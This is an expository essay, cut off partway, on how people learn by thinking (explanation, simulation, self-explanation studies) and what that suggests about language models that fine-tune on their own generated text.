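# Learning by thinking in people, and what it shows about models that train on their own outputs

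## What learning by thinking is, and how a model trains on its own outputs

Learning by thinking is gaining knowledge or ability through mental processes alone, without any new observation. For example, if three interlocking gears stand in a row and the left one turns clockwise, which way does the right one turn? A person who does not know the answer can learn it without touching a gear or asking anyone. Most people picture the left gear turning the middle one counterclockwise, and the middle one turning the right one clockwise.

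The term comes from the Princeton psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024) reviewed the evidence for such learning in people and compared it with the behavior of AI systems. Computer scientists have built methods by which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, trains on text that it generated itself. Lombrozo writes that systems can improve by learning from their own written reasoning, and that psychologists have long recognized a similar self-instruction in people. One could argue that because people can learn by thinking, a model can improve by training on what it generates. The strength of that argument depends on what people gain when they think, and on whether anything comparable happens when a model trains on its own text.

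### Observation, testimony and thought

In an earlier book chapter, *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life* (2019), Lombrozo set learning by thinking against two more familiar kinds of learning. Someone who turns a real set of gears and looks at the result learns from observation. Someone who asks a mechanic learns from testimony, which Lombrozo treats as a special kind of observation, since the mechanic's words also arrive from outside the head. The person who pictures the gears does neither. Of course the question came from outside, and so, years earlier, did whatever the person knows about how solid objects push one another. The definition rules out only new observation while the thinking goes on. (Why old material should yield anything new at all is a puzzle in its own right.)

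Lombrozo describes four kinds of learning by thinking. People learn through explanation when they try to say why something is so, and either understand it better or find that they understood it less well than they thought. They learn through simulation when they imagine an event unfolding, as with the gears. Charles Darwin used analogy when he compared the breeding of domestic animals with change in wild species and drew new conclusions about natural selection. Reasoning can be quite ordinary. A driver may know that today is Wednesday and that a certain parking lot is off limits on Wednesdays, but still have to combine the two facts to realize that they can't park there today.

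The 2024 article classifies thought experiments as simulation, giving the examples of Einstein imagining travel on photons and trains and Galileo imagining falling bodies. The earlier chapter treats them as the canonical case of learning by thinking in general. The difference matters little, because Lombrozo does not offer the four varieties as a fixed taxonomy and expects them to share underlying mechanisms. Solving the gear puzzle, for example, can involve more than one variety. Schwartz and Black (1996), in *Shuttling Between Depictive Models and Abstract Rules*, found that people began by imagining the motion, then noticed a pattern and turned it into a rule about numbers, and went back to imagining when the rule failed. A person who has worked out that every second gear turns the same way can answer for ninety gears without picturing any of them.

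All four varieties can be either corrective or generative. In corrective learning, a person finds a flaw in their existing beliefs. For instance, people who try to explain how a zipper works often discover that they cannot. In generative learning, a person forms a new belief or a new way of representing something, such as the rule about gears. Corrective learning can leave a person knowing that a belief is wrong but with nothing yet to replace it.

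### Three tests for a claimed case

People can easily credit thinking with a gain that came from something else, so a claimed case of learning by thinking has to pass three tests: the learner received no new information, gained more than a fair control did, and kept the gain.

Hints, answer keys and feedback all count as outside input, so a pure case of learning by thinking includes none of them. Such cases are rarer than the literature might suggest. Lombrozo points out that most experiments on analogy don't qualify, because the researchers give participants the analogy and leave them only to use it. Even asking participants to explain something might give them information. If an experimenter asks why an object belongs to a certain group, a participant may infer that there is a reason worth looking for. Lombrozo addresses this concern with experiments in which researchers equalized such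 cues between groups or checked whether participants drew the inference. On that evidence, the cues do not account for the effects of explaining.

The control matters because people who spend ten minutes explaining something have also spent ten minutes attending to it. In the typical experiment Lombrozo describes, all participants see the same evidence. Half explain it to themselves at set points, without feedback on their explanations, while the others do something about as demanding, such as thinking aloud or describing the objects. If the explainers do better on the same questions, the kind of thinking must have made the difference. For machines, the theoretical paper *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) calls for an equivalent control, in which both sides of a comparison use the same model and the same amount of computation.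 Otherwise, a method that only lets a model compute for longer may look like one that teaches it something.

A person can solve the gear puzzle on Monday but retain so little that they have to start from nothing on Tuesday. Han and colleagues allow for the same possibility in models. They distinguish processes that produce candidate knowledge from processes that make it durable, and they warn that a model can do better on a task without any durable learning inside the model. Understanding this distinction requires knowing where a language model stores what it has learned.

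### Weights, context and chains of thought

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and the weights together determine what the network produces from a given input. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers give the network a very large number of examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The weights store whatever the model retains from the training text.

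The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the context changes. The context is the text before the next token, including the user's question, any examples or documents, and the model's reply so far. A model can use information in the context that its weights do not hold. For example, if a user puts a few solved examples before a new problem, the model will often continue the pattern correctly, but it loses that help when the user removes the examples.

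A model's own words become part of its context, so it can help to have the model write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each sentence then gives later ones something to build on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once gave "sugar cube" and then justified it line by line. A model that reasoned first compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the riddle's wording and chose the coffee bean.

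Lombrozo opens the 2024 article with a neater example from OpenAI's GPT-4, a model now several generations old. A user asked whether 420 is 60% of 700. GPT-4 said no, wrote out the calculation, 0.60 × 700 = 420, and then corrected its answer to yes, without any correction or new information from the user. A single dialogue has no control, but the reason for the improvement is fairly clear, because GPT-4 gave its first answer before doing the calculation and its second with the result already in its context.

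The conversation did not change GPT-4's weights, however, so a new conversation with the same question would have had the same chance of a wrong "no". Lombrozo counts the exchange as learning by thinking, which is reasonable if learning means reaching a conclusion that one did not have, but the answer improved only within that conversation. Today's reasoning models work through a problem before answering and so tend to avoid the wrong first answer, but their weights don't change while they do this either.

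### How training changes the weights

For a change that outlives the conversation, developers have to train the model further, and they have two main ways of doing so. In supervised fine-tuning they supply texts, usually questions with good answers, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. For a question *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the algorithm reduces the sum over all tokens of

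−log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token in view of what came before it. A token that the model thought unlikely adds a lot to the sum and so has a strong pull on the weights.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying ones it is given. Each answer gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the result.

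Self-training uses either method with the model's own text as the material. It runs in a loop:

1. The model generates answers to a set of questions, often with a chain of thought for each.
2. Some procedure selects among them. It may consult an answer key, run the code, or ask the model itself to judge.
3. Training on the selected answers changes the weights.
4. The changed model generates the next batch, and the loop begins again.

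In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, an overview of the field, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require only that the self-improvement loop run without continuing human supervision, so a stronger teacher model or an outside verifier may still take part. To tell whether a given method is a pure case of self-improvement, one therefore has to check its selection step.

### The loop in practice

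An influential early version, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), relied on known correct answers. The researchers used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday matters. They showed the model ten questions with written rationales, or explanations of why an answer is right, and had it write rationales and answers for 9,741 more. They fine-tuned the original model on the rationales that ended in the correct answer, then repeated the process, using the improved model to write new rationales, until progress stopped. When the model answered wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for a rationale that led to it, and left the hint out of the training text.

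Zelikman and colleagues show that this selection amounts to a rough form of reinforcement learning. The direction in which the weights should move to get more questions right is

∇*J* = Σ E[ 1(*ŷ* = *y*) · ∇ log *p*(*ŷ*, *r̂* | *x*) ],

where *r̂* is the model's rationale, *ŷ* its answer and *y* the correct one. The sum runs over the questions, and E is an average over the model's attempts. The term 1(*ŷ* = *y*) equals one when the answers match and zero when they do not, so every failed attempt drops out, exactly as it does when a researcher deletes it from the training set.

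With ten examples in context and no further training, GPT-J answered 36.6% of a held-out set correctly. After the loop it answered 72.5% correctly, or 68.8% if the researchers left out the hinted rationales. The most informative comparison is with a copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on the correct answers alone, which reached 60.0%. Both models were trained using the answer key, so the self-written rationales must have contributed something beyond it. It is hard to say how much, because the STaR model also writes a rationale before each answer at test time, and some of its lead may come from that extra computation. The gain lasted in the sense that it was stored in the weights. But this isn't a pure case of learning by thinking, because the researchers used the answer key both to filter rationales and to provide hints.

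Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, gave their models questions without an answer key. The models wrote eight solutions to each question and checked every solution in three ways: whether one could recover the question from it, whether its facts and logic held, and whether it was correct. Each check ran five times, and a solution had to pass them all. After one round of training on the solutions that passed, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, improved from 59.3% to 69.3% on problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another contest.

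Lee and Liang also tried the same checks on the untrained model at test time, which took up to 168 calls per problem and yielded 68.0% and 45.3%. The trained model needed only one call, so its weights had evidently retained something from the checking. This is much closer to a pure case of learning by thinking than STaR is. Being given questions doesn't disqualify it, since the person with the gears was given one too. Known answers still played a small part, because Lee and Liang chose which version of the trained model to keep by its scores on other benchmarks, which have known answers.

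It is less clear how much the loop needs the selection step. In Lee and Liang's programming experiments, training on unfiltered solutions left the model worse than before. At Apple, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They sampled one solution for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty and one-line responses, and trained on the rest, right or wrong. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. As a control, they varied the original model's temperature, which controls how readily it picks less probable tokens, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

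The two results need not conflict, because the models and settings differ. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the temperature when they generated the training text and excluded the least probable tokens. This is a form of selection, but it does not depend on whether a program works. They think that training on this text suppresses stray tokens where only one continuation makes sense and preserves variety where several would. They believe the model already had much of the ability, but ordinary sampling had failed to bring it out.

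## How thinking can add knowledge when nothing new comes in

Zhang and colleagues think their model already had an ability it could not readily use. Psychologists have a similar explanation for an old puzzle about people. A person who learns by thinking ends up knowing more, even though they work only with what was already in their mind. In 1964 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn asked how a thought experiment, which relies only on familiar data, could lead to new knowledge of nature. Lombrozo points out that the same question arises for every kind of learning by thinking. If the knowledge was already in the person's mind, they did not learn it, and if it was not, it is hard to see where it came from.

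### Having information and being able to use it

Lombrozo's answer is that a person can have information without being able to use it for the task at hand. In the example of the parking lot that is closed on Wednesdays, the driver needs both the day and the rule to work out where to turn. Once the driver combines them and concludes that the lot is closed today, the driver can head for another lot, allow ten minutes for the walk back to the car and tell a colleague where to park. The two facts already implied that conclusion, but the driver could do none of these things before drawing it.

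The gain is more obvious with a longer chain of reasoning. In an example Lombrozo borrows, everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and a neighbor, Sarah, loves Taylor Swift. It follows that Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris. Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah, including Harris. Harris therefore loves someone, so everyone loves Harris, including Trump. The two premises are enough to reach this conclusion, but someone who accepts them is unlikely to see it before working through the steps.

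Accessibility is how easily someone can use stored information for a given task, and it depends on the form in which they hold it. Lombrozo compares this with Roman and Arabic numerals. The last digit of an Arabic numeral shows whether the number is even or odd, but the last symbol of a Roman numeral may not, since XIV (14) and XV (15) both end in V. Adding numbers column by column also works only with Arabic numerals. Rewriting XIV as 14 adds no information about the number, but it lets people use these methods.

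Aronowitz and Lombrozo (2020), in *Learning Through Simulation*, apply the same idea to the mind. They suggest that each mental process accepts only certain kinds of input. The information that guides a person's hands when they pour a drink may be in a form they can't put into words or reason from. But if they imagine pouring, that information shapes what they imagine, and they can describe and reason from the result. Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this representational extraction, in which a process uses information held in one form to create a new representation that other processes can use. They grant that it produces "new information" only in a limited sense.

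A 1999 experiment that Lombrozo describes provides some direct evidence that people hold information in this way. Schwartz and Black asked people about a narrow cup and a wide one, equally tall and filled to the same height. Only 18.8% correctly said that the narrow cup would have to tilt farther before the water poured out. When people closed their eyes and tilted the cups until imaginary water would pour, all of them tilted the narrow one farther. Handling a cup might supply new sensations, but people who only visualized the movement also did better than those who just gave a judgment. They evidently had information about pouring that they did not use when they answered the question directly.

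The information can also lie in how a process works, rather than in a stored fact. In another set of experiments, people chose between explanations for two symptoms and preferred the one that left fewer causes unexplained. Asked to justify their choices, they almost never mentioned simplicity, and none of them identified this preference. Lombrozo argues that such a preference functions as a premise, even though the person could not have stated it or used it in an explicit argument. Explaining can therefore reveal something that the person could not have reached by listing what they know.

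People need to learn by thinking because their time and memory are limited. They cannot work out every consequence of a fact when they first learn it, and they cannot tell in advance which consequences will matter. Lombrozo therefore sees learning by thinking as a way to produce knowledge on demand, and expects AI systems to rely on it less as they overcome these limits.

### Redescription and rationalization

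The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith had earlier proposed a similar process, which she called representational redescription. In Lombrozo's summary, knowledge is at first available only as part of a skill (level I). A person may then re-represent it in a form that other mental processes can use (E1), become conscious of it (E2) and finally be able to put it into words (E3). For example, someone who ties their shoelaces every morning may be unable to describe the knot. The levels are useful because they let us describe knowledge as more or less accessible. Lombrozo suggests, for instance, that rats might reach E1 by simulating events, while only humans reach E3.

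Karmiloff-Smith suspected that redescription was uniquely human and concluded that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s fell short of it. Today's language models can't be placed on her scale from their outputs alone, because they put everything into words. A fluent explanation does not show that a model has redescribed knowledge it could previously use only to perform a skill.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman, in *Rationalization is rational* (2020), finds the same kind of extraction in rationalization, which most psychologists regard as a failing. People often act first, then make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and sometimes adopt them. Cushman argues that this can be a good way to learn, because much of what people do comes from instinct, social norms and habit. Natural selection, cultural selection and reward have shaped these influences, so they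 tend to reflect something true about the world even when the person holds no belief about it.

Lombrozo illustrates the idea with a child who checks inside their shoe before putting it on because the rest of the family does. When someone asks why, the child reasons that there might be spiders. If that is why people in the community check their shoes, the child has learned something nobody told them. The child can also apply that reason in situations the habit doesn't cover. Cushman makes this point about Fiji, where taboos keep pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of it toxic. A mother who concludes that the food is dangerous may also decide not to give it to her baby or to anyone who is ill. Her conclusion would be partly wrong, since the taboo also covers some harmless species.

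The child's reason did not cause the behavior. Cushman calls such a reason a useful fiction because a person can learn from it even if it misdescribes their mind. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J write similar rationales from hints, and, like Cushman, they call this step rationalization. But the hints came from an answer key, whereas the child's habit came from the child's own past.

People also rationalize when there is no information to extract. In one experiment that Cushman discusses, researchers misled people into believing that they had unconsciously chosen one of two holiday destinations. Those who believed they had chosen Greece over Thailand came to like Greece better, although they had made no choice. Cushman accepts that rationalization can go wrong but maintains that it is useful on average. The experiment cannot test that claim because it deliberately removed the information,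 but it does show that people can feel they have found a reason when they have learned nothing.

### The objection from information theory

A result in information theory seems to rule out any gain from thinking alone. Let *W* be some fact about the world and *S* whatever a learner has stored. The entropy *H*(*W*) is the uncertainty about *W*, measured in bits, and *H*(*W* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has *S*. The difference between them is the mutual information:

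*I*(*W*; *S*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W* | *S*).

Now let *T* be the product of thinking about *S* without looking at the world again. According to the data processing inequality,

*I*(*W*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *S*).

*T* depends on the world only through *S*, so thinking can lose or preserve information about *W* but can't add any. Random changes don't help, because the inequality also covers random processing. If *S* is a language model's weights and *T* is text it writes, the text can't contain more information about the world than the weights do. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this seems to mean that data generated by a model add nothing to the model and its original training data.

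The objection does not apply when outside information enters during the process. Zelikman and colleagues used an answer key, which added information about the right answers, so the text they selected did not depend on GPT-J's weights alone. The inequality applies in full to a pure case of learning by thinking.

### Usable information

Mutual information measures what a learner with unlimited computing power could find out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Such a learner could break the code, so the encrypted message and the plain text contain the same information about the sender's plans, but an ordinary reader can learn the plans only from the plain text.

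To measure what such a reader can use, Xu and colleagues begin with a set *V* of the prediction rules available to the reader. Each rule *f* takes what the reader has and assigns probabilities to the possible values of *W*. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise that any of the rules can achieve:

*H*ᵥ(*W* | *S*) = min E[ −log *f*(*W* | *S*) ], over all *f* in *V*.

Usable information is the amount by which having *S* reduces this uncertainty:

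*I*ᵥ(*S* → *W*) = *H*ᵥ(*W*) − *H*ᵥ(*W* | *S*).

Suppose an encrypted message reveals whether an attack will come at dawn or dusk, and the two are equally likely. A reader who cannot decrypt it can only guess, so one bit of uncertainty remains and the usable information is zero. After decryption, no uncertainty remains and the usable information is one bit. The mutual information is one bit both before and after decryption. If *V* included every possible rule, usable information would equal mutual information.

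Processing can increase usable information without violating the data processing inequality, which is a theorem about mutual information, a different quantity. Xu and colleagues describe the increase as a violation, but *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, better describes it as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

The reader in this example needs someone else to do the decrypting, but a person who learns by thinking has to do it alone. This is possible if the learner can work out more with time than at a glance. They can work something out slowly once, store the result, and afterwards need only a quick look. Lee and Liang's trained model fits this pattern, since it could do in a single call roughly what the untrained model did only with lengthy checking.

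### Structure that a limited learner can pick up

Finzi and colleagues go further and measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can take from a body of data. They call this epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Imagine every program that can assign probabilities to the data *D* within a fixed time limit, and choose the program *P* that minimizes

|*P*| + E[ log₂ 1/*P*(*D*) ].

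The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits still needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, and the second measures how much of the data remains unpredictable within the time limit. Random noise and repeating patterns both have low epiplexity, noise because no program can compress it much and repeating patterns because a very short program captures them.

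Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that can each be on or off. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. The researchers ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned all there was to learn under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 they kept improving as training went on, which indicates high epiplexity, even though the three rules are about equally short and took the same computation to run.

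A striking example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. The rules of chess and the training method are both short, so by classical measures of information AlphaZero learned almost nothing. But its weights contain megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. A player with unlimited computing power wouldn't need this information, because it could work everything out from the rules.

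These cases show that computation can produce something worth learning, but they do not show that a model can learn from its own text. The models that studied the automata did not start out knowing the rules. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, contains a relevant warning: if a learner already has the code that generates the data, the epiplexity of those data can collapse. A model that trains on its own output is in just this position. In fact, if it samples from its own probabilities *p* and trains on everything it writes, the average push on its weights at the outset is zero:

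Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

The sum runs over all the texts *y* that the model could write. Their probabilities always add up to one, so the pushes cancel out. For a systematic gain, the training text has to differ from the model's ordinary output. Lee and Liang's checks made it differ, as did Zhang and colleagues' changes to the sampling.

### What stored information does not settle

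The idea of usable information answers the objection only for questions that the stored information bears on. If the campus changed its parking rules overnight, the driver's memory would be the same as if it hadn't, so no amount of thought could reveal the change. Similarly, decrypting a message shows what the sender planned, but not whether the sender changed the plan afterwards. If two states of the world would have left the learner with exactly the same information, the learner needs a new observation to tell them apart.

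In chess and mathematics, though, the inequality doesn't limit how much a player or mathematician can work out, because the rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from any position, and axioms determine what follows from them. Most questions about the world lie in between. A doctor's knowledge may make one diagnosis more likely than another without settling which is right. Careful thought can help the doctor work out those odds, but it can't replace a blood test.

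Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can learn a great deal of structure that is irrelevant to the task someone wants it to do, so more usable information is not always more useful.

### Why the results should be true

People can also think their way to false beliefs. In deductive reasoning this happens only if a premise is false, and good inductive reasoning makes a true conclusion likely. It is less clear why simulations or explanations should be reliable. Lombrozo argues that evolution, experience or, in AI systems, deliberate design has shaped these processes, so we would expect their results to be accurate to some extent. This is a reason to trust them moderately, but Lombrozo does not claim that it guarantees they are right.

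People can also check an answer against their other beliefs. Someone who recoils from a snake could explain the reaction by supposing that snakes bite, or that they shoot crossbows. As Cushman notes, either belief would account for the reaction, but the second conflicts with what else the person knows about animals. This check is only as reliable as those other beliefs. It is also hard to apply when people cannot tell what their answer depended on, which Aronowitz and Lombrozo consider typical of simulation. They suggest imagining the two cups again with more or less water to see whether the answer changes.

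For language models, training takes the place of evolution and experience. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, so it favors true statements only as far as people write them, and it favors common mistakes too. Later training with scored answers can correct this where the scores are accurate, as they often are in mathematics and programming. Elsewhere, a model may extract a popular error from its weights as easily as a fact.

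### The argument from human precedent

With these distinctions in place, it is possible to state the argument from people to models more exactly:

1. People can learn by thinking.
2. They do so by making stored information usable.
3. Language models also store information that they cannot readily use.
4. A model can extract some of this information and tell good results from bad.
5. Training on the good results makes the gain last.
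6. The model can repeat the process from its improved state.

Therefore, a model can improve, and go on improving, by training on what it generates.

The claims about models would support the conclusion even if no person had ever learned by thinking. The human cases make those claims more plausible because they suggest that a learner with limited resources can gain something without new input. The more alike people and models are as learners, the more support the human cases provide.

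Showing that people learn by thinking requires experiments with a fair control group and no hints or feedback. To show that this learning happens because thinking makes stored information usable, researchers can look for cases like the tilted cups, where people answer a question wrongly when it is asked one way and correctly when it is asked another. If people became more accurate about things their stored information could not settle, that would count against this explanation, but it is more likely that the experiment had accidentally given them a hint.

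Researchers can look for questions that a model gets wrong when it answers immediately but right when it reasons at length or answers many times. A lucky guess can look the same, especially on multiple-choice questions, so they need to know how often guessing would succeed. They also need to rule out that the question itself hinted at the answer. To find out whether a model can tell good results from bad, they should compare how well it judges answers with how well it produces them. AlphaZero had an advantage here because the rules of chess determine who has won.

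To find out whether a gain lasts, researchers have to test the trained model in a fresh context, with no more computation than the original model had. Lee and Liang's single-call result is evidence of this kind for mathematics problems, but it doesn't show whether the gain would survive later training on something else. To find out whether the process can be repeated, researchers have to run it for many rounds without new answers from outside and check whether the model's output is losing variety.

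## Explaining to oneself

Self-explanation means explaining new material to oneself rather than getting an explanation from a teacher or a book. A student might read that a wall of tissue divides the heart in two and work out that the wall must keep two supplies of blood apart. Some people do this spontaneously, but Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, notes that many learners don't do it without guidance or prompting. So in a typical experiment, one group gets prompts to explain and another doesn't.

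The learners usually have the material in front of them while they explain it, so most of these experiments don't test learning by thinking alone. However, the comparison group has the same material.

### The founding studies

*Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) reported on eight students learning mechanics from a university textbook. The students studied the chapters until they could answer questions on them, talked aloud while studying three worked examples, and then attempted 19 problems without feedback. The researchers divided them by score into four good students, who averaged 82%, and four poor ones, who averaged 46%.

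Worked examples tend to leave out the reasons for each step. In one, a block hangs from three strings that meet at a knot, and the textbook tells the reader to treat the knot as the body in question without explaining that the three forces have to cancel out there. Three of the four good students said they did not understand this step, but none of the poor students said so. Across all the examples, the good students noticed that they did not understand something 9.3 times per example, compared with 1.1 times for the poor students. The good students also gave about 16 explanations of the physics per example, while the poor students gave about four.

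The good and poor students started with a similar grasp of the theory. The researchers had divided Newton's laws into 12 components, and before the examples both groups could state 5.5 of them on average. While explaining the examples, the good students added three more, such as that the second law concerns all the forces on a body, while the poor students added almost none. But nobody had assigned the good students to explain, and they spent 13 minutes on each example, against about seven for the poor students, so they may have been more motivated or more able.

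In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested whether the act of explaining makes a difference. They asked fourteen eighth-graders to read 101 sentences about the circulatory system and explain each one aloud. Ten others read the same text twice. The explainers' test scores rose by 32 percentage points and the readers' by 22. On the harder questions, which required inferring something the text did not state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

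The researchers also reconstructed how each student thought blood moves around the body. In the correct picture, blood makes two loops from the heart, one to the lungs and back and one to the rest of the body and back. Eight of the 14 explainers ended up with this full picture, compared with two of the nine readers who did not already have it. The four explainers who produced the most inferences, 87 on average, all ended up with it, compared with only one of four who produced about 29.

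This experiment has weaknesses too. The researchers hoped that reading the text twice would take about as long as explaining it, but the explainers averaged two hours and five minutes and the readers one hour and six minutes. By asking the explainers at 22 points what a particular part of the system was for, the experimenter also showed them where there was something to infer.

About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong, but this did not seem to hurt their learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that putting a mistaken idea into words makes it easier to notice when a later sentence contradicts it. One boy believed that blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart first, he explained the sentence to himself and corrected his account. In such cases, explaining helps the learner notice the conflict, but the correction comes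 from the text.

### What the pooled studies show

Many researchers have since repeated this kind of experiment. In 2018 Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons from 64 reports in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They measured the benefit as

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*,

where *M*₁ is the average score of the learners who got prompts to explain, *M*₂ is the average of the other learners, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. (The full formula also includes a small correction for small samples.) The overall result was *g* = 0.55. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), an independent review of the meta-analysis, this means that slightly more than 70% of the prompted learners did better than the average of the others. The data came from 5,917 learners, and the confidence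 interval ran from 0.45 to 0.65.

The size of the benefit depended on what the other group was doing:

| Comparison group | *g* | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Got no additional explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| Got an explanation from the teacher or the materials | 0.35 | 6 |
| Used another strategy or technique | 0.30 | 7 |
| Mixed | 0.46 | 15 |

The second row addresses a doubt about the early studies. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that students who explain also end up with an explanation, and that they might learn just as much if someone gave it to them. The six comparisons, though few, suggest that producing an explanation helps more than receiving one.

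The kind of prompt also mattered. Prompts to explain a concept had an effect of 0.87, prompts to justify something 0.42, and prompts to explain one's own planning or performance had no reliable effect. Bisra also ran an online experiment with 126 people, in which general prompts, which contained nothing specific to the text, led to better short answers than either specific prompts or none. This is evidence against the idea that good prompts work by hinting at the answer.

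Clearing House Unterricht criticizes the meta-analysis for not adequately documenting how its authors searched for, selected and coded studies. The meta-analysis also had little data on study time. Only five of its 69 comparisons reported equal study time for both groups, and 47 did not report study time. The effect was 0.41 where times were equal and 0.72 where the explainers had more time. With so few equal-time comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if extra time accounts for part of the benefit.

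### When explaining has to compete for time

Explaining takes time that a student could spend on something else useful, such as solving more problems. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, in *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, compared the two with 69 children in grades 2 to 4, who were learning to solve problems such as 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8. Many children at this age think the equals sign means "add everything up". All the children learned a procedure for such problems and were given the correct answer after each attempt. One group solved six problems, a second solved twelve, and a third solved six and also explained how other pupils might have reached a right and a wrong answer, and why each answer was right or wrong.

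The explainers did better than the children who had solved only six problems, but not reliably better than those who had solved twelve. The explainers scored slightly higher than the latter group on understanding how equations can be laid out and on adapting the procedure to new problems, but neither difference was statistically significant. A study of this size could easily miss a small benefit. The explanations were also rather thin, since only 6% of answers to the "why" questions mentioned that the two sides have to be equal.

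Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Less, Explain More*, gave 92 adults 60 minutes to practice calculus. Those who only solved problems got through 58.9 on average, while those who also wrote explanations got through 16.9. The two groups' scores improved by almost the same amount, 9.4 and 9.3 percentage points. On questions where the right answer was that the problem did not give enough information, the explainers scored 11.9 points higher on their written explanations but were not significantly better at choosing that answer from a list.

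The explainers learned as much from fewer than a third as many problems. This could be because explaining helps people learn more from each problem, but the explainers also received feedback. A language model graded every explanation, identified what was missing, and supplied an example explanation after two failed attempts. A language model also scored the test explanations, so the explainers may partly have learned what earns a high score from such a grader. Chen and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of explaining from that of the feedback.

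An earlier meta-analysis, *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, is more favorable. It found a small to moderate immediate benefit, which was similar whether or not researchers had controlled the time, but much less evidence that the benefit remains after a delay. Together, these studies support a modest advantage for explaining in some kinds of learning, but give little reason to expect it to work better than every other use of the same time.

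Self-explanation may offer no advantage for learning plain facts. *No Causal Self-Explanation Effect for Factual Knowledge* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 208 people learned fictional facts by either explaining or re-reading them. The two methods worked equally well, both immediately and two weeks later. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as the average in Bisra's meta-analysis.

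This result makes sense if explaining works by making stored information usable. If a text states that an imaginary river is 300 kilometers long, nothing the reader already knows will help them work out the number. But an eighth-grader reading about the circulatory system already knows things about walls, pumps and pipes that can help them understand how the heart works.

Within the explaining group, people who made more correct inferences remembered more facts, even though explaining did not help the group as a whole. Such correlations may not mean that explaining helps people learn. *Allow Me to Explain* (Modrek and Lombrozo, 2024) found that the quality of 127 children's explanations in a reasoning task predicted their mathematics and English scores the following year, even after accounting for earlier scores. Explaining may have helped these children learn, or they may have explained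 well for the same reasons they later did well in tests.

### Noticing what one does not understand

Explaining can help by showing people that they understand less than they thought. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After trying to explain step by step how some of the devices worked, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

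This is a pure case of corrective learning. Nobody told the participants that their accounts were poor, and they lowered their ratings before seeing any expert explanation. Just by trying to explain, they learned that they understood less than they had thought, though they still didn't know how a zipper works.

People might also have become more modest after any demanding task. To check this, Rozenblit and Keil ran similar tests with other kinds of knowledge. Confidence fell much less when people had to recall facts such as the capitals of countries, and it held up well when they described a familiar procedure or the plot of a film. The illusion therefore seems particularly strong for explanations. One reason may be that people holding a zipper can see how its parts fit together, so they think they already know what they could work out by looking at it.

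The physics students show why noticing a gap is useful. When the good students realized that they had not understood a line, they went on to explain something in 85% of cases. The poor students seldom noticed a problem, so they rarely had this prompt to explain.

### Looking for a broad pattern

Explaining also changes what people look for. Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo tested this in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010) with pictures of eight robots of two invented types. Body shape was an obvious clue to type but was wrong for two of the robots. Foot shape correctly identified all eight, but the pattern was harder to spot because no two robots had quite the same feet.

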